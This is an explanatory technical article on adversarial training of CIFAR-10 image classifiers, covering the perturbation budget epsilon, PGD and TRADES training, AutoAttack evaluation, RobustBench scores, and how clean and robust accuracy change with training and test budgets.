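# Robustness, accuracy and the perturbation budget epsilon in adversarial training on CIFAR-10

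## Adversarial training and what epsilon measures

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to keep its answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to an image. At each training step, an algorithm alters the images to raise the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered images with their original labels. Epsilon (ε), the perturbation budget, is the largest change the algorithm may make to any single pixel value.

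Much of the research on the method uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton took from a larger set and labelled. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). The training set has 50,000 images, and the test set has 10,000, exactly 1,000 from each class. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so a network receives each image as a list of 3,072 numbers.

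*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" and showed that a network's prediction could be changed almost at will with alterations too small for a person to see. Images altered to fool one network also tended to fool others, even those trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation that needs only a weighted sum. If a model adds up n inputs, with weights of average size m, an attacker can raise the sum by εmn by shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, that increase is about 96m, although no pixel value moves by more than about 3% of its range. The increase is this large because all the shifts push the sum in the same direction. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically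 move the sum by about 1.7m if the weights are equal in size.

### The ℓ∞ ball and its units

Let x be an image and δ the change to it. The ℓ∞ norm of δ, written ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute value among its 3,072 entries. The images within reach of an attacker with budget ε form the set

B(x, ε) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε }.

Mathematicians call this set a ball, but it is a cube in 3,072 dimensions, centred on x with sides of length 2ε. At ε = 8/255, a pixel value of 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 255, so a value of 3 can change only to values from 0 to 11.

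The ℓ∞ norm limits each pixel value separately, so changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change. Changing a single value by 8/255 and changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 both have an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255. Their Euclidean (ℓ2) lengths are about 0.03 and √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, so budgets in the two norms are not interchangeable. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, sets the CIFAR-10 budget at 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks and 0.5 for ℓ2 attacks. Changing every value by 8/255 is therefore within the ℓ∞ budget but more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

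Researchers write the same ℓ∞ budget in several ways. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the 0 to 255 pixel scale and write ε = 8. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and write ε = 0.031, which is about 7.9/255. In older work, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 0.1, but this is not equivalent to 25.5/255 because they measured it on preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

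### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues put adversarial training into one formula. Let θ stand for the network's weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training then seeks

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the allowed change that hurts this network most on this image. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem, which is to find weights for which even that worst change does little harm. Epsilon enters only as the size of the region that the inner search covers. With ε = 0 the region shrinks to the image itself and the formula becomes that of ordinary training, as Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, point out. A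 network trained in this ordinary way, on unaltered images only, is a standard model.

Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so training relies on an attack that approximates it. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, which puts the image at a corner of the cube unless some values reach the limits of 0 or 255 first. If the loss were a linear function of the image, no allowed change would raise it more. In a deep network the loss is not linear within the cube, and the gradient at the centre becomes a worse guide to the loss at the corners as ε grows. FGSM is fast, but *Towards Evaluating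 the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) warns against treating it as an optimal attack.

The same work credits Kurakin and colleagues with the obvious refinement, which is to take several smaller steps and measure the gradient afresh after each. Mądry and colleagues adopted this as projected gradient descent (PGD), with a random starting point x⁰ inside the ball and the update

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

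Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed region. For an ℓ∞ ball, the projection clips each pixel to within epsilon of its original value. Take the pixel value of 120 again, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2. If the attack starts at 125 and the gradient keeps pushing the value upward, it moves to 127 and then to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. The value stays at 128 unless the gradient changes sign.

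PGD-10 means PGD with ten steps. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with seven steps of size 2. The more recent *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. These steps add up to 20/255, enough for a pixel value to cross the 16/255-wide cube from one face to the other.

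One iteration of adversarial training with PGD runs as follows.

1. The training program draws a batch of images with their labels.
2. It adds a random change within the budget to each image.
3. With the weights held fixed, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, takes a step of size α and clips. It repeats this for the chosen number of steps.
4. It computes the loss on the altered images, using the original labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.
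5. It discards the altered images. The next time an image comes up, the weights will have changed, and the attack has to start again.

Step 3 uses most of the compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

Step 4 treats the altered image as fixed, even though a change in the weights would also change which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut for smooth functions and exact maxima, but common network components have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues concede this and rely instead on experiments, which showed that the loss on altered images fell steadily during training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly,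 without outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The evidence is suggestive, but it cannot rule out a rare point with a higher loss that PGD never reached.

### TRADES

The min-max objective trains on altered images alone, with no separate term for the unaltered ones. Zhang and colleagues proposed a loss with a term for each, under the name TRADES:

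L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(f(x), f(x′)).

In this formula f(x) is the network's output, a probability for each class. The first term is the ordinary loss on the original image. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the altered and original images. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much a changed prediction counts relative to an error on the original image. At β = 0 only ordinary training remains. Zhang and colleagues used values of 1 and 6 in their main experiments. Raising β generally increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Epsilon is a separate setting that determines how far the attack may search.

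The attack in TRADES differs slightly from PGD on the ordinary loss. It pushes the prediction away from the network's own output on x, so the second term does not use the correct label. It starts at a tiny random displacement from x because, at x itself, the two outputs agree and the gradient is zero.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the two budgets

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test images x for which the network gives the correct label at every point of B(x, ε).

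Zhang and colleagues express robust error as the sum of the error on unaltered images and a "boundary error", the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that some allowed change would cause it to misclassify. If a network misclassifies 10 of 100 test images and an attacker could cause it to misclassify 40 of the other 90, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%. Because the boundary error cannot be negative, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

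For a fixed network, true robust accuracy equals clean accuracy at ε = 0 and can only stay level or fall as ε grows. If ε₁ is smaller than ε₂, then B(x, ε₁) lies inside B(x, ε₂), so any image the network classifies correctly throughout the larger ball is also classified correctly throughout the smaller one. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who may change pixel values by more than half their range can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The network must give that grey image a single label, and each class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so robust accuracy can then be no higher than 10%. A constant classifier, which gives every image the same label, has a robust accuracy of 10%.

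This ordering applies to one fixed network. It does not settle how networks trained with different values of ε compare, so the two uses of epsilon need separate names. The training budget is the ε that limits changes to the images during training, and the test budget is the ε that limits the attacker during evaluation. Mądry and colleagues, for instance, trained a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and then attacked it over a range of test budgets. The trainer can choose the training budget freely, like the learning rate, but the test budget is part of the trainer's claim about the network. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the practical rule that an attack must respect the limits stated for a defence. An attack at 16/255 may reveal something useful about a network claimed to be robust at 8/255, but it does not refute that claim.

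### AutoAttack, and why weak attacks flatter a network

Croce and colleagues note that computing true robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so evaluators run attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and weaker attacks give looser bounds. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network looked about ten percentage points more robust under FGSM than under PGD with 20 steps. Certification methods prove lower bounds, which often fall far below the true value. If measured accuracy rises when the test budget is enlarged, the attack must be at fault, because the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does.

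A network can also defeat an attack without being robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise unusable, which gradient-based attacks could not use. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows how this can happen by accident. A network converts raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged but pushes the probability of the chosen class towards 1. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss then shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD stops changing the image. On one published CIFAR-10 model, dividing the logits by a constant made PGD effective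 again.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove such failures without hand-tuning. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. This version of PGD begins with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point found so far.
- Auto-PGD on a loss built from ratios of differences between logits, so that multiplying them by a constant has no effect. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.
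- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which uses random search and the network's output scores, with no gradients, for up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This matters even when the attacks are about equally strong, because they often succeed on different images. If two attacks each break 40 of 100 images, and 35 of those are the same, together they break 45.

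Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models, across several datasets, and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, because its result is also only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. To limit overestimates, RobustBench accepts only networks that have usable gradients, give the same output every time and run no optimisation while classifying, and it lists a lower figure whenever another attack produces one.

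## The 8/255 benchmark on CIFAR-10 and the scores reached on it

Researchers usually compare ℓ∞ robustness on CIFAR-10 at a single test budget, 8/255. Using the same budget makes results from different years comparable, but the work that established it contains little argument for choosing 8/255 over, say, 6/255 or 10/255.

### How 8/255 became the convention

Mądry and colleagues trained and attacked their CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 in 2017. They wanted altered images to still look like the originals, but they did not derive this value from that aim. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 76.5/255, which is more than nine times the CIFAR-10 budget. Their MNIST network still kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 45.8% for the CIFAR-10 network, so the difficulty of a given epsilon depends on the dataset.

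The group published its code and invited other researchers to attack the networks. According to Croce and colleagues, testing new attacks on these networks and on those of Zhang and colleagues became common practice. Anyone who wanted comparable results had to use the same budget or one close to it. RobustBench marks seven entries as using Zhang and colleagues' budget of 0.031 but ranks them with the other entries.

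When Croce and colleagues set up the leaderboard in 2020, they took its budgets from the existing literature. They explained that researchers had chosen these budgets so that "the true label should stay the same" for every image within the budget. This requirement rules out budgets that are too large, but it does not single out 8/255, because any smaller budget would also meet it. Even 8/255 may not fully meet it. In a small study with human participants, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of images attacked at this budget no longer fit their labels.

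The 8/255 budget persists largely out of habit, but it also has practical merits. The standard model on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255, while the best networks exceed 70%, so the budget still separates strong methods from weak ones. The leaderboard also gives entrants a reason to train at 8/255, because Croce and colleagues want test conditions to match those used in training. However, testing at a single budget doesn't show how quickly a network loses accuracy as the budget grows, and two networks that tie at 8/255 may differ at 4/255 or 12/255.

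### Other standard budgets

The usual budget for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. In practice, networks withstand these attacks better than ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, even though an ℓ2 attacker can use the whole budget to change a single pixel value by half its range, far more than 8/255. On an early version of the RobustBench front page, with entries up to late 2020, the best robust accuracy was 80.53% at ℓ2 0.5 and 65.87% at ℓ∞ 8/255.

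Croce and colleagues set the ℓ∞ budget at 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still uses that budget. In its experiments, an extra training signal from the internal features of an image generator raised one network's clean accuracy from 74.67% to 76.86% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 54.88% to 55.53%.

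Certified training, which aims to produce networks whose robustness a program can prove, usually uses an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 or 8/255 on CIFAR-10. One common method of proof replaces each pixel value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε, then calculates, layer by layer, the range each later value in the network could take. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no change within the budget can alter the label. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, and the excess tends to grow with epsilon. Proofs are much easier to obtain at 2/255, but 8/255 allows comparison with ordinary adversarial training.

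Only one network in RobustBench's 8/255 table has a proven lower limit on its robust accuracy. It is a five-layer model from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020), with a clean accuracy of 44.73%, a proven accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy must lie between the last two figures, which differ by only 40 test images.

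This certainty came with much lower accuracy. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, also from 2020, has an entry with 85.34% clean accuracy and 53.42% AutoAttack accuracy, but its network is far larger, so the proof requirement does not explain the whole difference. The 2020 score for certified training also does not represent later certified methods, since Croce and colleagues do not rank networks by proven accuracy.

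### Clean and robust accuracy since 2017

The network that Mądry and colleagues released scores 44.04% under AutoAttack. On 2 April 2026, the top-ranked network on RobustBench, by Bartoldson and colleagues, scored 73.71%. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 87.14% to 93.68%.

Many of the improvements in between relied on more training images. Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled photographs in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), and Gowal and colleagues combined extra data with a larger network in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). Rebuffi and colleagues followed with *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021). In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang and colleagues trained on 50 million synthetic images. Peng and colleagues used the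 same number in *Robust Principles* (2023) but modified the network's architecture. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench without any additional images is 58.09%.

Most of these networks are WideResNets (WRNs), a family of convolutional networks. In a name such as WRN-70-16, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to a basic version. A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate to one another.

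The scores below are percentages for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. Leaderboard figures are as of 2 April 2026, and "lowest measured" means the lowest robust accuracy recorded on the leaderboard under any attack.

| Year | Work | Architecture | Clean | AutoAttack | Lowest measured | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 | Leaderboard |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues (TRADES, ε = 0.031) | WRN-34-10 | 84.92 | 53.08 | 53.08 | Leaderboard |
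| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 89.69 | 59.53 | 59.53 | Leaderboard |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 91.10 | 65.88 | 65.87 | Leaderboard |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 92.23 | 66.58 | 66.56 | Leaderboard |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 | 70.69 | Leaderboard |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | Modified WRN-70-16 | 93.27 | 71.07 | 71.07 | Leaderboard |
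| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 | Leaderboard |
| 2024 | MeanSparse | WRN-94-16 with an added operator | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 | Leaderboard |
| 2025 | Wu, Song and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 95.76 | 74.97 | – | Self-reported |

The self-reported score comes from Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a network with 302 million parameters for 10,000 epochs with TRADES, using 50 million synthetic images. They describe the result as a gain of 3.9 points over the previous record, but they are comparing it with the score of Peng and colleagues. It is 1.26 points, or 126 test images, above the score of Bartoldson and colleagues. The paper's abstract gives 74.97% and its table of results 74.94%, a difference of three images.

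The network was not on the April 2026 leaderboard, so it had not passed the separate evaluation that RobustBench's maintainers run on submitted models. Outside checks of this kind have sometimes lowered a score considerably. There is no particular sign that this score is too high, since Wu and colleagues used a standard vision transformer with no added component that might block an attack.

### MeanSparse and attacks beyond AutoAttack

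MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack score on RobustBench but ranks second. It is an operator added to a network after training. At chosen points, it replaces values close to their average with the average itself, which removes small disturbances before they reach later layers. Adding it to the WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues raised AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.08 points.

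The flattening that removes small disturbances also obstructs gradient-based attacks, because the gradient is zero wherever the operator's output is constant. Evaluators can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which computes the gradient as if the operator were a smooth function. Auto-PGD with BPDA reduced MeanSparse's score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network.

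The same pattern appears with other networks. On the network of Peng and colleagues, MeanSparse raised AutoAttack accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the stronger attack reduced it to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench lists 42.67% for the network of Wang and colleagues. With MeanSparse added, the network scores 44.78%, but only 42.25% under the stronger attack. All these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so they cannot prove that MeanSparse makes a network less robust, but they weaken the claim that it sets a new record.

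Other attacks have exposed larger overestimates. One network on RobustBench, built on a model by Rebuffi and colleagues, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Its score fell to 64.20% when evaluators also tried altered images made by attacking the model it was built on. The score of a defence called k-winners-take-all fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. At the bottom of the table, four published defences have robust accuracies below 2%, although their clean accuracies are between 89% and 94%.

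### The clean accuracy that robust networks give up

Wu and colleagues' network has a clean accuracy of 95.76%, higher than that of the standard model on the leaderboard. This does not show that robustness no longer reduces clean accuracy, because the standard model is a WideResNet-28-10, not the best ordinary classifier available. In the July 2026 preprint *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) set out to supply the missing comparison for all 186 robust networks in four RobustBench tables, including 98 in the CIFAR-10 table for ℓ∞ 8/255.

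Each gap is the clean accuracy of the robust network minus that of a standard model. The gap depends on which standard model is used, and Bunzel used several. Some came from public rankings of ordinary classifiers, where the best CIFAR-10 score was 99.50%. Others had the same architecture as the robust network, or a related one where he found no published score for that architecture. The gaps below are averages in percentage points, and the last column also gives the number of exact architecture matches.

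| Setting | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Gap to best standard model | Gap to same or related architecture | Gap for exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10) |
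| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30) |

With architectures matched, the average gap on CIFAR-10 is about four points smaller at ℓ2 0.5 than at ℓ∞ 8/255. Part of this difference may come from which networks researchers happened to submit to each table. Wu and colleagues list two cases that are closer to a controlled comparison, with the same architecture, number of synthetic images and training length at both settings. The WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 95.54% at ℓ2 0.5 and 93.25% at ℓ∞ 8/255. The ViT-L/2, after 2,000 epochs, has 96.82% and 94.75%. These differences of 2.3 and 2.1 points suggest that training at the ℓ2 setting does reduce clean accuracy less, but by a smaller margin than the four-point average.

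Among the 98 networks, the certified network with 44.73% clean accuracy has the largest gap to the best standard model, at 54.77 points. Without it, the mean gap would be about 11.6 points instead of 12.01. It did not affect the architecture-matched average, where the largest gap is 15.76 points. The 98 also include the four defences with almost no robust accuracy. A network that is not robust can easily keep its clean accuracy, so including these four makes the accuracy lost to robustness look smaller than it is.

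The gaps are also uncertain because only 41 of the 96 matched networks in the ℓ∞ table have an exact counterpart. For the large WideResNet-70-16, Bunzel used the 95.34% accuracy of a standard WideResNet-40-8, although a standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0%. If a standard WideResNet-70-16 would be more accurate than this substitute, the true gap is larger. Many of the robust networks also trained on millions of synthetic images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. The smallest matched gap, 0.11 points, appears to come from an entry that combines two networks, one of them not trained for robustness.

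*VanillaBench* has a single author, and some of its figure captions contradict its tables. In one caption, Bunzel states that no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the mean in the table is 87.49%. Another caption gives the gaps for exact matches as 4.8 to 7.8 points, but in the table they range from 2.18 to 15.76. He also treats MeanSparse as the most robust network based on its 75.28% under AutoAttack, a figure that was later corrected. The tables are the safer source because their count of 98 networks and their largest gap both match the leaderboard.

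An older experiment is consistent with the average gap for exact matches. Mądry and colleagues reported that their wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training at 8/255, a loss of 7.9 points. More recent networks lose less. The ten with the highest AutoAttack scores in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ set average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best standard model.

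## How clean and robust accuracy change as the training budget rises

Training at 8/255 already reduces clean accuracy, and larger training budgets reduce it further. Their effect on robust accuracy is harder to isolate because researchers often raise the test budget at the same time, which itself lowers robust accuracy.

### Equal training and test budgets

In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) trained PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, at four budgets from 8/255 to 32/255. The runs served as a reference for single-step methods, which need less computation. Each run lasted 30 epochs and used PGD-10, or PGD-20 at 32/255. The results below are percentages for the final networks, averaged over three random seeds. PGD-50-10 is an attack with 50 steps from each of ten random starting points.

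| Training and test budget | Clean | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack | Share of clean accuracy that survives AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 80.55 | 50.67 | 46.95 | 58 |
| 12/255 | 72.37 | 38.60 | 33.30 | 46 |
| 16/255 | 67.20 | 29.34 | 22.29 | 33 |
| 32/255 | 34.70 | 16.10 | 11.48 | 33 |

Lin gives one "noise magnitude" for each set of results, which implies that the training and test budgets were equal. The results also suggest this. Clean accuracy depends only on training, so the training budget must have changed, because clean accuracy falls at every step. The test budget must have changed too. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, trained a similar network at 16/255, and it kept 46.21% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Lin's 22.29% is less than half of that, which makes sense only if Lin attacked the network at 16/255.

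As the training budget rises from 8/255 to 16/255, clean accuracy falls by 13.35 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 24.66. The loss of clean accuracy accounts for 13.35 points of the AutoAttack drop, and the other 11.31 come from a rise in what Zhang and colleagues call boundary error, from 33.60% to 44.91%. Boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly until they are attacked.

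From 16/255 to 32/255, clean accuracy drops by another 32.50 points, but AutoAttack accuracy drops by only 10.81 because it was already low. Under AutoAttack, the network trained at 32/255 classifies just 148 more test images correctly than a constant classifier, which scores 10%. The network now misclassifies almost two-thirds of unaltered images, which leaves the attacker fewer correct predictions to overturn. The boundary error shrinks to 23.22% for this reason, so the smaller error doesn't indicate greater robustness. Lin also doubled the number of attack steps in training for this last run, so epsilon is not the only difference.

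The choice of attack matters more as the budget grows. AutoAttack accuracy is 3.72 points below PGD-50-10 accuracy at 8/255 and 7.05 points below it at 16/255. Between these budgets, accuracy falls by 42% under PGD-50-10 and by 53% under AutoAttack, so relying on PGD alone would underestimate how steeply robustness declines.

The strength of the training attack also matters. Lin repeated the series with the weaker PGD-2. At 8/255, clean accuracy was 85.07%, 4.52 points higher than with PGD-20, and AutoAttack accuracy was 42.97%, 3.98 points lower. In this respect, training with a weak attack at a large budget resembles training at a smaller budget. At 32/255, PGD-2 gave a clean accuracy of 48.45%, well above the 34.70% from PGD-20, but its AutoAttack accuracy was 3.77%, below the 10% that a constant classifier would get.

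Clean and robust accuracy are less well documented for training budgets below 8/255. Neither Lin nor Addepalli and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 or 4/255. As a rough guide, Lin's network trained at 8/255 should score between 46.95%, its AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, and 80.55%, its clean accuracy, when attacked with AutoAttack at 4/255. A network trained at 4/255 would probably have higher clean accuracy, but estimating the increase from a straight line between ε = 0 and 8/255 would be a guess.

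### Separate training and test budgets

Addepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested each one at several budgets, so readers can compare training budgets at a fixed test budget, and vice versa. For the existing methods in the comparison, they kept the version of each network that did best against a seven-step PGD attack on 1,000 held-out images.

The experiments covered PGD training, TRADES and three variants. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), combined here with the TRADES loss, perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) and adversarial training with early stopping (ATES) stop the attack on an image once it has succeeded to a chosen degree, and raise that threshold as training proceeds.

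In the table below, accuracies are percentages. The scores at 12/255 and 16/255 come from GAMA-PGD, a strong gradient-based attack with 100 steps.

| Method | Training budget | Clean | AutoAttack at 8/255 | GAMA-PGD at 12/255 | GAMA-PGD at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 30.84 | 15.77 |
| PGD | 10/255 | 79.38 | 48.68 | 32.40 | 18.18 |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 36.95 | 26.73 |
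| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.42 | 33.32 | 19.27 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.12 | 20.24 | 10.10 |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47 | 49.87 | 33.47 | 19.66 |
| AWP | 10/255 | 80.32 | 48.89 | 32.88 | 19.17 |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63 | 40.55 | 27.06 | 15.92 |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.36 | 48.14 | 29.39 | 15.18 |
| FAT | 12/255 | 80.27 | 45.13 | 29.08 | 16.18 |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.27 | 47.34 | 34.31 | 22.93 |
| ATES | 8/255 | 84.29 | 48.56 | 29.36 | 14.70 |
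| ATES | 10/255 | 80.95 | 49.12 | 32.44 | 18.36 |
| ATES | 16/255 | 66.78 | 47.52 | 37.47 | 26.50 |

The PGD rows show how much of the fall in Lin's series probably comes from the harder test. Under GAMA-PGD, the network trained at 8/255 scores 49.03% at a test budget of 8/255 and 15.77% at 16/255, a loss of 33.26 points. Training at 16/255 raises the score at 16/255 to 26.73%, recovering 10.96 points, about a third of the loss. Robust accuracy falls when both budgets rise together because the larger test budget lowers it more than the larger training budget raises it.

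At a test budget of 8/255, the robust accuracy of the network trained at 16/255 is 2.37 points lower than that of the network trained at 8/255. A larger share of its correct predictions stay correct under AutoAttack (71% compared with 60%), but it classifies far fewer clean images correctly. Addepalli and colleagues attribute much of the lost clean accuracy to training images that partly resemble another class when altered at 16/255 but keep their original label.

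Of the two PGD networks, the one trained at 8/255 is more robust at a test budget of 8/255, and the one trained at 16/255 is more robust at 12/255. If accuracy changes roughly linearly between those budgets, the two are equally robust at about 9/255. At smaller test budgets, the network trained at 8/255 has both higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy. The network trained at 16/255 is more robust at larger budgets, but its clean accuracy is 16.19 points lower.

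ATES follows the same pattern as PGD training. FAT is less regular. Its network trained at 12/255 scores lower at a test budget of 8/255 than those trained at 8/255 and 16/255. Differences in tuning may explain this, because Addepalli and colleagues searched for settings that gave several of these methods a clean accuracy near 80%. Two rows of the same method may therefore differ in more than the training budget, so small gaps between them are weak evidence of the budget's effect.

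The GAMA-PGD scores are also upper bounds on robust accuracy, and are probably slightly above the true values. For some of the networks, Addepalli and colleagues report AutoAttack accuracy at 16/255, which is 18.23% for TRADES trained at 8/255 and 17.00% for PGD trained at 10/255. Both figures are about a point below the corresponding GAMA-PGD scores, a much smaller difference than the 10.96 points that PGD training gains at 16/255.

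### Why TRADES does not follow the pattern

TRADES reverses the result for large test budgets. The network trained at 16/255 has 10.10% accuracy against attacks at 16/255, compared with 19.27% for the network trained at 8/255. The network trained at 16/255 is also less accurate at 8/255, at 12/255 and on unaltered images.

Accuracy at 16/255 also falls under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, from 27.82% to 18.87%. This drop is nearly the same size as the one under GAMA-PGD, so a quirk of that attack does not explain the result. AWP with the TRADES loss also does worse at every test budget after training at 16/255, although its accuracy falls by less.

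A small weight β could explain why TRADES failed at 16/255, since it favours clean accuracy over robustness. The clean accuracies are consistent with this: TRADES trained at 16/255 keeps 75.30%, compared with 64.93% for PGD training. However, it is unclear which β the two TRADES runs used. Addepalli and colleagues used values from 1.5 to 3 for their own method, but these values do not apply to the TRADES networks they compared it with. Without runs at several values of β, we cannot conclude that TRADES must fail at 16/255, only that this setup did.

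TRADES also trains on a somewhat weaker attack, because it searches for inputs that change the prediction instead of inputs that give a high loss on the correct label. When Addepalli and colleagues made a similar substitution in their method, accuracy at 16/255 fell from 22.73% to 21.17%. An effect of that size would explain only a small part of the nine-point drop.

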